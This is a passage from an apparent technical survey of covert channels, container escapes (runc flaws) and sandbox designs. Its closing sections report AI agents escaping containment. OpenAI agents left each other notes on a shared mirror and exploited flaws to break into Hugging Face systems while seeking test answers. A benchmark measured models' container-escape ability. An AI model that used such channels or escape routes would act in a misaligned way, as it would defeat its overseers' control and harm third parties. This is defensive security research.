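Firecracker, the lightweight virtual machine that Wang and Zheng recommend for hostile workloads, is in the first row, with a ratio of 1.79. Its storage was set up much like a common quick-start configuration. Kata also leaked when it gave its virtual machines direct access to a shared folder tree on the host. Ordinary virtual machines leaked only when the host's cache was on.

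Storage settings therefore mattered more in these tests than the choice of virtual machine. But the tests do not show that bypassing the cache removes the leak completely. Each average came from 200 readings, and an earlier read should not slow a later one, so a ratio of 0.79 suggests considerable random variation, which could have hidden a small leak. The team also did not measure the bit rate between virtual machines, so it is unclear how much data this channel could carry.

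### Writes to a shared disk

Programs share a disk when they write as well as when they read. The kernel holds changes in memory before writing them to disk. A program that must not lose data, such as a database, can have the kernel write its changes immediately. On Linux, the call fsync does this for one file, and syncfs does it for every file in the file system, including files that belong to other programs. The time syncfs takes therefore depends on how much other programs have recently written.

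In *I Know What You Sync*, Gu, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2024) used this delay to send messages. Neither the sender nor the receiver needed administrator rights, but the sender needed permission to write a file, and the receiver needed to call syncfs and use a precise clock.

| File system | Bits per second | Error |
|---|---|---|
| ext4, the usual Linux default | 940 | 0.01% |
| ext2 | 3,280 | 1.6% |
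| XFS | 4,980 | 0.15% |
| NTFS, the Windows file system | 7,610 | 1.9% |
| NTFS, between two Docker containers | 230 | 2.4% |

The paper presents the NTFS result as a test of Windows, but the programs ran on Linux with an NTFS driver, so the result does not show that Windows programs can use the channel. The ext4 rate is more relevant to most Linux machines than the headline rate of 5,000 bits per second, which comes from XFS.

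Containers reduced the NTFS rate by a factor of about 33. Gu and colleagues attribute this to Docker's overhead, noting that an idle syncfs call took over 600 times longer in the container test. But they measured the two idle times on different processors, with different file systems and clocks, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

The delays also revealed what victims were doing. On Linux, the attack identified which of 100 websites a victim had opened in Chrome, with an F1 score of 94%. The F1 score accounts for both missed and false identifications. On an Android phone, the attack identified which of 15 apps was starting, with an F1 score of 93%. It could also detect when another container started or stopped.

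Limiting how often a program may call syncfs would help. When the team cut the attacker's measurements on Android from 150,000 to 15 per second, the attack's score fell to 8%, close to guessing. But programs that depend on the call might lose data in a crash. The team also suggests letting syncfs write only the caller's own changes, which would fix the cause of the leak but change what the call does.

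Two studies from 2024, one by Chen and colleagues and the other by Jiang and Wang, used fsync instead. According to Gu and colleagues, both teams built covert channels from the competition between programs that call fsync at the same time. This is less useful for spying than syncfs, because the victim has to call fsync too rather than just write something. Jiang and Wang tried to identify websites using fsync and could do so reliably for only two.

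### Kernel tables and network counters

The kernel keeps tables of, among other things, the locks that programs are waiting for and the timers they have set. Finding an entry generally takes longer when a table is fuller, so how long a program's system call takes can depend on what other programs have put in the table. According to Abudraham and colleagues, KernelSnitch (Maar et al., 2025) used such timing differences in lock and timer calls to learn about the kernel's internal state.

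A file policy doesn't affect this leak, because the program opens no file. A seccomp filter could refuse the calls, but multithreaded programs rely on kernel locks to coordinate their threads. The general remedies are to give each container its own tables or to make every lookup take the same time. Either would require changes to many parts of the kernel.

*Exploiting and Mitigating Information Leakage at the Container-Kernel Interface* (Dipta, Marin and colleagues, 2025) reports other leaks through shared kernel state that persist in hardened containers. The attacks could reveal that two containers were on the same machine and what software was running in serverless clouds, where customers run code without managing a server.

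Network counters provide a slower channel that can reach much further. Each IPv4 packet carries an identification number, which helps the receiver reassemble the packet if it arrives in pieces. For some kinds of traffic, Linux took these numbers from 2,048 counters that all containers on the machine shared. *Subverting Stateful Firewalls with Protocol States* (Klein, 2021) showed that one computer could affect a counter by causing a server to send packets, and another could detect the change in the replies it received. The two computers never contacted each other, so a firewall that blocked traffic between them did not stop the message.

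In one of Klein's scenarios, a container on an isolated network leaks data through another customer's container, which runs a public service on the same machine. The attacker does not need to control the second container. The Linux channel carried between 400 and 3,000 bits per hour, depending on the type of traffic. Even the faster rate is just under the Orange Book's acceptable limit of 1 bit per second.

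The sender generally needed administrator rights on its own machine to forge packet addresses, although a variant for programs inside a container did not require them. The sender also had to send packets to the server, or to itself in the container variant, so a sandbox that refuses every network operation would block it. Linux and Windows had both changed how they chose identification numbers after attacks published in 2019. Those changes made the numbers hard to predict, but the counters were still shared.

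### Leaks in the processor

Programs also share the processor's caches and the memory chips, and leaks through them need different remedies. The best-known case is Meltdown, an attack that researchers disclosed in 2018. It let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory through a flaw in many processors. Operating systems responded by removing most of the kernel from the memory map that programs run with, and Intel corrected the flaw in later processors.

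Meltdown was a defect, but two programs can also signal each other by competing for a processor that works as designed. Gruss and colleagues cite an earlier memory-chip channel that carried about 600,000 bits per second with a 0.4% error rate. File permissions do not affect these channels. Operators can run the programs on separate hardware, or use a kernel that clears shared processor state when it switches between them.

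### Do these rates survive on a busy machine?

Most of these experiments used machines with little other activity. Gruss and colleagues, for example, saw no false keystrokes in an hour of monitoring an idle system, but that result is weak evidence of the error rate on a server with hundreds of active programs.

Other activity can nevertheless make a page cache leak clearer. Abudraham and colleagues ran up to 60 programs that constantly read large files on a host limited to 8 gigabytes of memory. Reads from disk slowed greatly, in some cases by orders of magnitude, while reads of pages that another container had just used stayed fast. But the receiver read each page immediately after the sender had used it. On a busy machine, the kernel might discard the page before a receiver that waited longer could check it. The researchers also measured the difference in read times, not the bit rate, which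 could fall because each slow read delays the next bit.

Noise reduced the accuracy of the syncfs attack more. The attack scored 96% at identifying which of 20 YouTube videos somebody was watching on an otherwise quiet machine. The score fell to 80% with one browser tab open in the background and to 75% with five. Guessing would have scored about 5%. Klein's channel works best on a server with almost no other traffic, although repeating each bit can compensate for a small amount of it.

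Even heavy noise would not protect a short secret on the faster channels. If a busy machine raised the Docker channel's error rate from zero to 40% without slowing the sender, the capacity formula gives about 14 bits per second, enough to send a 256-bit key in about 18 seconds. Noise protects better against side channels, because a victim who types a password once gives the attacker no repeated input for correcting errors.

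### What would remain without incidental permissions?

If an operator could remove every incidental permission, so that two programs could each use only their own project folder, the programs would have no library in common. This would close the fastest Linux channel in these studies, because the Linux page cache channels described above depend on a shared file. A cruder signal would remain, because a program that fills the machine's memory can still push another program's files out of the cache and slow it down.

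The disk channels would partly remain, because writing to the project folder is a task permission. Refusing syncfs would stop the attack by Gu and colleagues, and few jobs need that call, but programs that write to the same disk would still delay each other. The network counters would remain wherever the job itself needs a network. Any program that makes system calls would still have a channel through the kernel's tables, and any program that runs at all would have one through the processor's caches. Even under OpenBSD's strictest setting, which lets a process only compute and exit, the process still shares a processor with other programs.

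| What the programs share | Permission it rests on | Boundary crossed | Bits per second | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page cache, Linux (Gruss and colleagues) | Reading a common file | Firejail sandboxes | 56,000 | Under 0.00003% |
| Page cache, Linux (Neela and colleagues) | Reading a common file | Processes | 302,000 | Under 0.0003% |
| Page cache, web server (Gruss and colleagues) | Reading a public file | Machine to network | 3.1 to 7.7 | 0.2% to 0.35% |
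| Page cache, image layers (Abudraham and colleagues) | Reading a common image file | Docker and gVisor containers | 291 to 478 | 0% to 1.96% |
| Page cache, host storage (Abudraham and colleagues) | Reading from a common disk image or folder | Virtual machines | Timing difference only | – |
| Pending disk writes (Gu and colleagues) | Writing a file, calling syncfs | Processes | 940 to 7,610 | 0.01% to 1.9% |
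| Pending disk writes (Gu and colleagues) | Writing a file, calling syncfs | Docker containers | 230 | 2.4% |
| Packet counters, Linux (Klein) | Sending network packets | Isolated network to internet | 0.1 to 0.8 | About 0.1% of ones missed, by design |

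## Container escapes that began from something the container needed

A leak, such as a page cache channel, gives a confined program information but does not let it open the host's files or run commands there. A container escape gives it that access, so most escapes are also large leaks.

A leak can also make an escape easier, for example by revealing a kernel version with known flaws or a password that lets an attacker escape without exploiting a flaw. Sometimes a single defence has to prevent both leaks and escapes. According to GitLab's copy of the 2025 advisory on masked paths, masks hide information and also stop privileged containers from performing destructive operations on the host. If a mask fails, the result depends on which file it covered.

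### What a container has to be given

A container needs a root file tree, normally supplied by an image, a procfs where programs can look up their own processes, and device nodes such as the null device and a terminal. Its first program also inherits some open file handles. A handle is a process's reference to a file it has opened, and it keeps working even if the process could not open the file again by name.

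Something outside the container has to set it up. Docker, Kubernetes and containerd commonly use runc, a program that starts with the host's privileges, prepares the container's file tree and devices, and then starts the container's own program. Administrators also use runc to run further commands in an existing container. Other host tools copy files in and out, attach shared folders or add graphics drivers. Like runc, these tools have to work on files that the image's author or a program in the container may control.

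A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged one tricks into misusing its authority. In the abstract for the talk *Path Safety in the Trenches*, runc maintainer Aleksa Sarai (2025) wrote that the attacks on container runtimes with the best return for the attacker have generally involved the file system, often through a confused deputy. One reason is that file trees such as procfs contain so many valuable targets.

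### The runc flaws

The 2019 flaw involved procfs, which gives each process a link to the program file it is running. When runc entered a container, this link led to the host's own copy of runc. A malicious container could overwrite that copy and run code on the host as root (Sarai, 2019, *CVE-2019-5736*). The attack required someone to start a container from the attacker's image, or to run a command in a container the attacker had already been able to change. The container systems LXC and Apache Mesos had similar flaws. The fix makes runc run from a temporary copy of itself, so the container never has access to the host's file (Sarai, 2019, *nsenter*).

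Containers need some open file handles, but they didn't need the one involved in the 2024 flaw. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that runc had left open a handle to the host's control-group directory. A container could use it to get a working directory outside its own file tree, and from there reach all the host's files. The fix in Sarai (2024, *runc*) closes handles that the container doesn't need and checks that its working directory is inside the container.

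In November 2025, Sarai announced three related flaws in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*. runc masks a file by mounting the null device over it. In one flaw, runc didn't check carefully enough that the object it mounted was the null device, so an attacker could make it expose a writable procfs file instead. If the null device was missing, runc skipped the mask and left the file underneath readable, which caused a leak instead of an escape. Another flaw was a similar mistake with the console, the device node for the container's terminal.

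The third involved the procfs files that runc writes to when it assigns a security label to the container's processes. Security modules such as AppArmor use these labels to decide which rules apply. An attacker could redirect runc's writes to other procfs files, which could leave the container without its label, crash the host or allow an escape.

All three attacks required a container with custom mounts (extra files or folders attached to its file tree), and Sarai said that people who ran only trusted images were not exposed. Two other runtimes, crun and youki, appeared to have similar flaws. The fix took more than 20 patches, which check device nodes more strictly and replace many operations on path names with operations on open handles. The maintainers also audited every place where runc writes to a file.

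These changes initially broke some working containers. Sarai estimated that about 3% of attempts failed under a deliberately extreme load, and some images with broken symbolic links no longer started. Extra patches fixed both problems before the public release. AppArmor's default rules allow access to the console, and Sarai warned that a stricter policy might also break ordinary containers.

runc could not avoid the problem just by using a different procfs, either. According to CVELogic's *runc container escape and denial of service due to arbitrary write gadgets*, LXC uses the host's procfs for its own operations and is therefore probably safe from the label flaw. But runc uses the container's procfs because this avoids another kind of attack.

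A less serious flaw followed in June 2026. A malicious image could make runc delete certain files on the host, or create a few fixed links there, while runc was setting up the device directory. Sarai (2026), in *CVE-2026-41579*, rated the flaw 3.3 out of 10 because the attacker couldn't choose the file names or the link targets. Docker users were safe because Docker covers the image's device directory with its own read-only layer, but users of containerd and Podman, another container system, were exposed. The fix again replaced path names with handles.

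User namespaces would have helped against all these flaws. They can make the container's root user an ordinary, unprivileged user on the host.

| Published | What the container was given | runc versions affected | Effect of user namespaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | procfs link to the running program | All | Block the attack if set up correctly |
| January 2024 | Open file handle | 1.0.0-rc93 to 1.1.11 | Reduce the damage |
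| November 2025 | Null device | All known versions | Block the harmful writes |
| November 2025 | Console | 1.0.0-rc3 onwards | Block the harmful writes |
| November 2025 | procfs files for security labels | All known versions | Block most harmful writes if runc itself also runs without root rights |
| June 2026 | Device directory | Before 1.3.6 and 1.4.3 | Limit which host folders the attacker can affect |

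In slides from January 2026, Sarai (2026), in *Path Safety “in the Trenches”*, noted that most people still don't use them.

### Why host tools confuse the two file trees

*Bulkhead* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general explanation for many of these flaws: a container has its own view of the file tree, but it shares one file-system layer in the kernel with the host. When a host tool looks up a path inside the container, the kernel does not distinguish the container's files from the host's. If a symbolic link in the container leads the tool to a host file, the kernel allows the tool to open it because the tool is privileged. The tool therefore has to enforce the boundary between container and host itself.

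A tool that follows a path the container can change may open a file outside the container in two ways. It may follow the path without checking that the result is still inside the container. Or it may check the path correctly but look it up again when it uses the file, by which time the container may have changed where the path leads. Handles prevent the second mistake if the tool checks and uses the same open object, because changing the path then doesn't change which file the tool has open.

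Every tool in the chain has to preserve this protection. Kubernetes fixed a 2017 flaw by checking a path and passing an open handle to another tool. That tool converted the handle back into a path, which the container could change, but this only became known in 2021. The developers of runc fixed a timing flaw published in 2019, then reintroduced it in 2021 while fixing a different flaw. The reintroduced flaw wasn't disclosed until 2023.

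Handles have risks too. Linux 5.6 added a system call that can keep a path lookup inside a chosen directory, and runc's switch to this safer call caused one of the handle leaks behind the 2024 flaw. runc has still continued to move toward using handles. According to its release notes, version 1.5 opens the container's root file tree once and uses that handle for most operations while starting the container.

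A change to the kernel could enforce the boundary for every tool. Fan and colleagues cite an earlier design that did this during path lookup, but Linux has not adopted it. They also warn that such checks may interfere with legitimate operations between host and container.

### Searching for more of these flaws

Fan and colleagues counted 47 published flaws of this kind from the past decade and built a system, also called Bulkhead, that combines a language model with conventional program analysis to find more. It looks for functions in which a host tool handles files that a container controls, traces how a path reaches the privileged operation, and compares the steps with patterns from older flaws. It then tests each suspected flaw in isolation.

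The team ran it on 82 container projects. It identified 271 relevant functions, flagged 35 of them, and confirmed 20 previously unknown flaws in 18 projects. Eleven of the flaws were in toolkits and build tools, eight were in container management tools, and one was in an AI sandbox. The AI sandbox flaw was in OpenHands, a coding agent whose file-download function could return files from outside the agent's workspace.

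These 20 make up about 30% of the combined total of 67 flaws. The paper puts their share of the flaws found over the past decade at 43%, but that figure compares them with only the earlier 47. Only three of the 20 had received official vulnerability numbers when the team wrote the paper.

In a controlled test on 68 functions, 25 of which had known flaws, Bulkhead found 23 of the 25 and raised 5 false alarms. Of its alarms, 82.1% were correct (its precision), and it found 92.0% of the flaws (its recall). OpenAI's Codex, using a newer model and a general prompt, found 13 and raised 9 false alarms.

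The figure was lower in the survey of real projects, where the team confirmed only 20 of 35 alarms, or 57%. In the controlled test, more than a third of the functions had a flaw, and Bulkhead wrongly flagged 5 of the other 43, or about 12%. In the survey, the 15 unconfirmed alarms came from 251 functions, or about 6%. Bulkhead raised false alarms less often in the survey, but flaws were so much rarer there that a larger share of its alarms were false.

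AI agents can also exploit known flaws. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) tested models on their 18-task benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench. The first models they tested reliably escaped through common configuration mistakes but solved none of the hardest tasks. The later Claude Mythos Preview saturated the benchmark.

### The package mirror at OpenAI

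According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents noticed one another through a shared package repository, an internal mirror that let them install software without contacting public servers directly. In May 2026, agents in separate runs began leaving each other notes there. They did this with a credential they all shared and did not need to exploit a flaw.

The mirror had network access that the agents lacked, and it became another confused deputy when agents later exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. In July, some of these agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the tests they were taking.

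OpenAI had already stopped giving new runs the shared credential in early July, but agents found another way to leave notes. After discovering the break-in, the company removed the mirror from that research environment, required all work there to run in small virtual machines, and initially blocked all outbound traffic. Its new design puts high-risk code behind two independent layers of network controls and isolates, restricts or replaces any supporting service that the code can still reach.

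### Are the permissions themselves dangerous?

Each of these cases needed a software flaw or a shared credential as well as the incidental permission, which suggests that such permissions are not dangerous in themselves. The runc repairs support this, because containers still receive a procfs, a null device, a console and a root file tree but can no longer escape through the repaired flaws. Docker's containers also needed a device directory in June 2026, but Docker's extra layer protected them.

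The reply also fits the first stage of the OpenAI incident. An agent has to read packages to install software, but it doesn't have to leave files where other runs can find them. By the removal test, that part of the access was too broad. However, withdrawing the credential did not stop the notes, because the agents could still change something on the mirror that other runs could see, which is enough for a storage channel.

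The need for a separate flaw is less reassuring when an operator has to choose permissions without knowing which flaws exist. Suppose a sandbox depends on n operations in which a host tool handles container-controlled files, and each independently has a probability p of containing an exploitable flaw. The probability of at least one flaw is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Fan and colleagues confirmed 20 flaws in 271 functions, or about 7.4%. At that rate, the probability that at least one of ten such operations is flawed would be about 54%. This is a rough illustration, since flaws in one project may share a cause and many can be exploited only under particular conditions. Bulkhead probably also missed some flaws. But the estimate shows why an operator can't treat each flaw as an isolated accident.

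The risk of escape depends mainly on whether a more privileged program acts on something that the confined program can influence. Reading a time-zone file may reveal where the user lives, but it doesn't normally make a host tool act on the container's files. A host tool does act on them when it sets up a device directory from an untrusted image or copies finished work out of a sandbox. Copying work out is often part of the job, so an operator who removed every incidental permission would still face this risk.

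## Ways to keep software working with less exposure

A program that reads a file through an incidental permission usually gets the host's own copy and whatever information it reveals. The program may work just as well with a handle it opened earlier, an answer from a helper process, a substitute file, or its own kernel. Processor timing is harder to hide because there is no file to replace, so the designer has to partition the hardware or make its timing less precise.

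### Opening files before confinement

Many programs read their incidental files once, soon after they start. Capsicum, presented by Watson, Anderson and colleagues in 2010 and now part of FreeBSD, takes advantage of this. The program starts with ordinary access, opens the files and connections it will need, and limits what each handle can be used for, for example to reading. It then makes a system call to enter capability mode permanently. From then on, the kernel refuses any operation that refers to something by a system-wide name, such as a full file path, another process's number or a network address. The program can still use its handles, but it can open more files only inside directories for which it has a handle.

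In this mode a program can't look up arbitrary paths, so it can't check which applications or documents the user has. But libraries often open files later than the programmer expects. If a program prints its first local date after confinement, the C library can't open the time-zone file and falls back on UTC. FreeBSD has helper functions that load the time-zone data and translated error messages before confinement. This keeps the dates correct, but the program can still see the user's time zone.

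Other needs arise only while the program runs, such as finding the network address of a server that the user has just named. FreeBSD handles these with helper services called Casper. The program connects to a service before it is confined and can limit the requests it will be able to make later. Once confined, it sends the service a server name, and the service uses its own access to look up the address and return it. The program never reads the name-resolution settings, which in the AISI experiment contained an employee's name. But the helper has more privileges than the program whose requests it carries out, so a flaw in it could make it a confused deputy. And if the service will look up any name, the program can hide data in the names it sends.

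The main drawback of Capsicum is that someone has to change the program to use it. Watson and colleagues needed only about 100 lines to adapt Chromium, which already ran its page-drawing code in separate processes. A compiler that searches many folders for its input would need more work.

OpenBSD's pledge and unveil also let a program confine itself after it starts, but the program can keep using ordinary paths. The first call to unveil hides the whole file tree except the path it names. Later calls add paths, each with permission to read, write, execute or create, and a final call locks the list. Trying to access a path outside the list produces "does not exist" whether or not anything is there, so the error doesn't reveal whether a file exists. The program then uses pledge to declare the groups of operations it still needs, and it can give up more later.

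Adapting a program to pledge and unveil often takes only a few lines, partly because pledge has built-in exceptions for certain files. These exceptions let the program read the host's own copies, so it can still see the true time zone.

Both systems work best for a benign program that might later open a malicious file. A program that is malicious from the start can read anything it can access before it confines itself, or never confine itself at all. A trusted launcher can apply the restrictions instead, but the launcher's author then has to work out what the program needs, as with any other policy.

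### Building a separate file tree

A constructed view doesn't require changes to the program. bubblewrap, a small Linux launcher, creates a mount namespace whose root is an empty file system in memory. It attaches the host folders the operator lists, either read-only or writable. It can also add a few device nodes, a fresh /tmp, and a procfs that shows only the sandbox's own processes. Then it starts the program with this tree as its root. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Claude Code uses bubblewrap on Linux.

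The operator can replace individual files in this tree, for example swapping the host's time-zone file for a neutral one and the real account list for one with a single invented user. But folders mounted from the host, such as /usr, still reveal their file names and leave the page cache channel open. The private procfs also still shows the host's total memory and load.

This approach breaks software that needs a file nobody added to the sandbox. Some Linux distributions restrict ordinary users' access to namespaces because attackers have used namespaces to reach kernel flaws. On those systems, bubblewrap may need extra configuration.

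Substitution also works for secrets. Willison describes Deno Sandbox, a hosted service that gives a program a placeholder instead of the access key it needs. When the program sends a request to an approved server, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key. The program never has the real key, so it can't send the key elsewhere. A hostile program can still make harmful requests to the approved server while it runs.

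### Replacing the kernel's answers

Status files need a different kind of substitute because their contents change constantly. The developers of the container system LXC created LXCFS, a file system that an ordinary program on the host provides. The container's manager places LXCFS files over selected procfs files, such as those for memory, processors and uptime. When a program in the container reads the memory file, the kernel passes the request to LXCFS. LXCFS finds the program's control group, looks up the group's memory limit and current use, and generates a memory report from those figures.

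LXCFS can replace the host's total memory in `/proc/meminfo` with the container's own limit. This hides the host's total in that file and often makes software work better, because a language runtime that reads the container's limit won't size itself for the host's full memory. But LXCFS covers only some files, so masks have to hide other sensitive ones, such as the energy meter. A program that requests total memory through a system call instead of a file may still get the host's figure. Each read also takes longer, and reads fail if LXCFS stops running.

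gVisor replaces far more. It places its own kernel, written in the programming language Go, between the program and the host. When the program makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and does the work itself where it can, keeping its own records of processes, memory and network connections. It makes only a limited set of calls to the host, and a seccomp filter refuses the rest. The program's status files come from gVisor's records, so host-wide totals don't appear in them. A program that exploits a flaw in gVisor's kernel still has to get past the filter.

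gVisor has to imitate Linux closely, and software can fail where it does not. Wang and Zheng mention build tools that depend on subtle details of system calls. Programs that make many calls also slow down, because each takes a longer route. And gVisor leaves the page cache channel through shared image files open.

### Sandlock's divided approach

Sandlock gives up the separate file tree to keep overhead low enough to confine every command an agent runs. It needs no administrator rights, image or namespace. Its main design rule is that the kernel handles whatever can be decided in advance. Landlock restricts which folders a command can read or write, and seccomp blocks unwanted system calls. A supervisor process outside the sandbox handles requests whose safety depends on details known only at run time.

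When a program opens a network connection, it gives the kernel a pointer to the destination address. If the supervisor checked the address and then let the original call continue, another thread could change the address in between. Sandlock therefore copies the address once, checks the copy, and uses it to make the connection itself. It also looks up approved server names when the sandbox starts and keeps the results fixed. This removes one reason to let the program contact a name server, although a long-running program may lose its connection if the server's address changes.

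The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a run. An operator could allow network access while an agent installs packages and withdraw it when the tests start. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on a program's name to detect a change of task like this, since a hostile program can rename a tool. Changes to files can go into a separate layer, which the operator inspects and then keeps or discards.

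The performance tests ran on an ordinary six-core workstation. One test measured Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, and another sent small messages back and forth between two programs.

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the unsandboxed rate |
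| Time within which 99% of Redis requests finished | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | Roughly three times as long |
| Typical round trip for a small message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The Redis differences between Sandlock and no sandbox are within the normal variation between runs. The last row shows that the supervisor adds about 35 microseconds per message when it has to handle each one. That delay is negligible for an agent waiting 100 milliseconds for a language model, but it might matter for two local programs that exchange thousands of small messages.

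These tests leave out the work that coding agents do most. A build opens thousands of files, and when Sandlock captures file changes in its default way, the supervisor also handles the calls that open them. Wang and Zheng report that Python, Node, make and pytest ran unmodified once they had access to temporary directories and the null device, but they do not report how long a build took. They measured start-up times only for Sandlock, Docker and no sandbox, and the times they list for bubblewrap, gVisor and Firecracker do not come from the benchmark they describe.

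Sandlock reduces exposure less than its feature list suggests. Its supervisor intercepts calls that open files and list directories, but the published list of intercepted calls does not include those that only read metadata, so Landlock's metadata gap probably remains. Sandboxed programs can also still read other host-wide totals and use the page cache channel.

### Giving the program its own kernel

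In a virtual machine, most incidental reads reveal only the guest system. A microVM is a virtual machine with a small guest kernel and few simulated devices, so it starts faster and gives an attacker fewer targets. Firecracker's developers reported in 2020 that Firecracker, which runs microVMs, started a guest's software in about 125 milliseconds and used less than 5 megabytes of memory per machine, not counting the guest's own memory.

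Start-up time matters most if every command gets a new machine. At 30 commands a minute, a start-up time of 125 milliseconds adds almost 4 seconds of waiting per minute, while Sandlock's 6 milliseconds add less than 0.2 seconds. An operator can avoid most of this delay by keeping one machine for the whole session, but then one command can leave files or running processes for the next.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a microVM sandbox that runs Claude Code on a Mac. One command starts a virtual machine with a small Linux kernel and attaches the current folder. A program inside the guest sets up the folder and opens a channel to the host. Claude's credentials stay outside the guest, and a proxy on the host adds them to the agent's requests to the model.

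The host still has to share quite a lot for the agent to be useful:

- The agent can read, change or delete anything in the current folder, including its git history.
- SideKernel copies the user's Claude skills, plug-ins and agent definitions into the guest, and these may describe the user's work.
- When a program in the guest opens a network port, SideKernel makes it available on the Mac automatically. Prasakis accepts the risk that a malicious agent could use this to offer a harmful service to software on the host.
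- The user can paste text and images from the Mac into a Claude session, and can approve requests for files outside the folder.
- Anthropic's model service stays reachable even when the user switches off all other outside traffic.

The last exception is the kind an outside researcher used to get files out of Claude Cowork, so the proxy must also reject requests that carry an attacker's own credentials.

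A user can save installed packages and settings so that later sandboxes start with them. This saves time, but it may also keep changes made by a hostile program, which could carry information from one project to another.

Prasakis, who developed SideKernel, compared it with four similar products using 23 tests of features that users want. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. Some tests give points for sharing with the host, so a high score does not mean less exposure. SideKernel gained points for clipboard access but lost one because users can't approve individual network destinations. SideKernel has not had a formal security review, and the comparison did not measure speed or memory use.

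A survey for the same project suggests that convenience matters more than speed. Of 68 people who used coding agents, 26 currently used a sandbox. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, 8 had trouble with networking, 8 had to set everything up from scratch, and 4 found the sandbox slow. The sample was small and a third of respondents worked in security, so Prasakis expects sandbox use to be lower among developers generally. Developers also can't test native Mac applications in a Linux guest, so some would have to work outside it even if it were fast.

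If the agent runs outside the sandbox, the code inside no longer needs to share its connection to the model service. In the "external sandbox" pattern that Willison helped develop, the agent makes requests to the model service from outside and sends only its code to the sandbox. The agent still has to be confined, since instructions hidden in the code's output could influence it.

### Dividing or blurring time

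Even with separate kernels, two programs can detect each other through the processor's caches. Time protection, which Ge and colleagues added to an experimental version of seL4 and published in 2019, gives each program its own share of the hardware or clears shared hardware between turns.

The kernel assigns memory so that different programs use different parts of the large shared cache. Each program or group of programs gets its own copy of the kernel, because shared kernel code would also leave traces in that cache. Some parts of the processor can't be divided this way, such as its smallest caches and the records it uses to predict a program's next step, so the kernel resets them whenever it switches from one group to another. The reset takes longer after some programs than after others, and this difference would leak information if the next program started immediately, so the kernel waits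 until a fixed time has passed before starting it.

If a reset takes between 5 and 20 microseconds, the kernel must make every switch last at least 20 microseconds. With a switch every millisecond, the machine loses 2% of its time. Programs also run more slowly when they have a smaller share of the cache.

The design depends on the processor clearing all the relevant state, and Ge and colleagues found that ordinary processors cannot clear all of it. The 2022 work on full temporal partitioning gave an open-source processor an instruction that clears this state, which reduced performance by about 2%. Memory bandwidth remains shared, so programs running at the same time on different cores can still slow each other down.

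The 2019 proposal for proving time protection is to prove that an operation's duration depends only on state that the kernel has divided or reset. Another program's secrets then can't affect the duration, so the proof doesn't have to predict exactly how long each operation takes. In the 2023 work, this property is expressed in a form that can connect to seL4's existing proofs about storage channels. Such a proof still assumes that the hardware behaves as its model describes. seL4 is also not a drop-in replacement for Linux, so ordinary tools would normally run in a guest system on top of it.

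An easier defence is to give programs a less precise clock. Browser makers did this in 2018, after researchers disclosed Meltdown and related attacks. In the page cache measurements by Neela and colleagues, reading a page took 0.9 microseconds from memory and 47 from disk. A clock that advances every 100 microseconds would usually hide that difference for a single page. But reading 100 pages would take 90 microseconds from memory and 4,700 from disk, a difference that is easy to measure with the same clock. A program with several threads may also be able to make its own clock by using one thread as a counter.

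Random delays have a similar limit, because averaging removes noise. If each reading has a random error with standard deviation σ, the error in the average of n independent readings is:

σₙ = σ / √n

If random delays average 1 millisecond and vary by about as much, averaging 10,000 readings reduces the error to 10 microseconds, well below the 46-microsecond difference between reading from memory and from disk. Those readings would take at least 10 seconds, so two cooperating programs could send about 0.1 bits per second, or a 256-bit key in about 43 minutes. The delays would also make every ordinary read from memory take about a thousand times as long. Noise is more useful against a side channel if the victim's action happens only once.

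### Which design closes which leak

In the table, "open" means the leak remains, "replaceable" means the operator can supply a neutral value, and a dash means the design does not address the leak.

| Design | File names and metadata | Host status figures | Language and time zone | Page cache | Processor timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsicum | Closed outside directories it holds | Mostly closed | Open if preloaded | Open for shared files | Open |
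| pledge and unveil | Closed outside listed paths | Depends on declared operations | Open | Open for shared files | Open |
| bubblewrap | Closed for omitted paths | Processes hidden, totals open | Replaceable | Open for shared files | Open |
| LXCFS | – | Selected totals replaced | – | – | – |
| gVisor | Closed for omitted paths | Replaced | Replaceable | Open for shared images | Open |
| Sandlock | Metadata probably open | Memory total replaced | Depends on the policy | Open for shared files | Open |
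| MicroVM | Closed outside shared folders | Replaced | Replaceable | Open if the host caches shared storage | Open |
| Time protection | – | – | – | – | Closed except for memory bandwidth |
| Coarse clocks and noise | – | – | – | Slower | Slower |

Operators can combine measures from several rows. A microVM with its own storage and a neutral time zone prevents most of the exposure in the first four columns, though on a personal computer an agent may infer from such a bare environment that it is in a test.

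### Is stronger isolation enough for capable agents?

Security specialists and AI safety researchers drew different lessons from the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) discusses this dispute. Green, a cryptographer, describes the task as mostly refereeing other people's arguments.

Many security practitioners blame poor defences. Willison quotes the security specialist Thomas Ptacek, who thinks an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped in the same way, given suitable tools. "This is only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes", Ptacek wrote. Green's account gives this view some support. An OpenAI team saw an agent posting to the shared message board in late May and did nothing. The company acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the package mirror. It then rebuilt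 the server but didn't fix a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to a research cluster.

Anthropic's incidents fit this explanation even better. According to Willison, the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had reached real systems on the internet. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left access enabled, so Claude did not have to break through any isolation.

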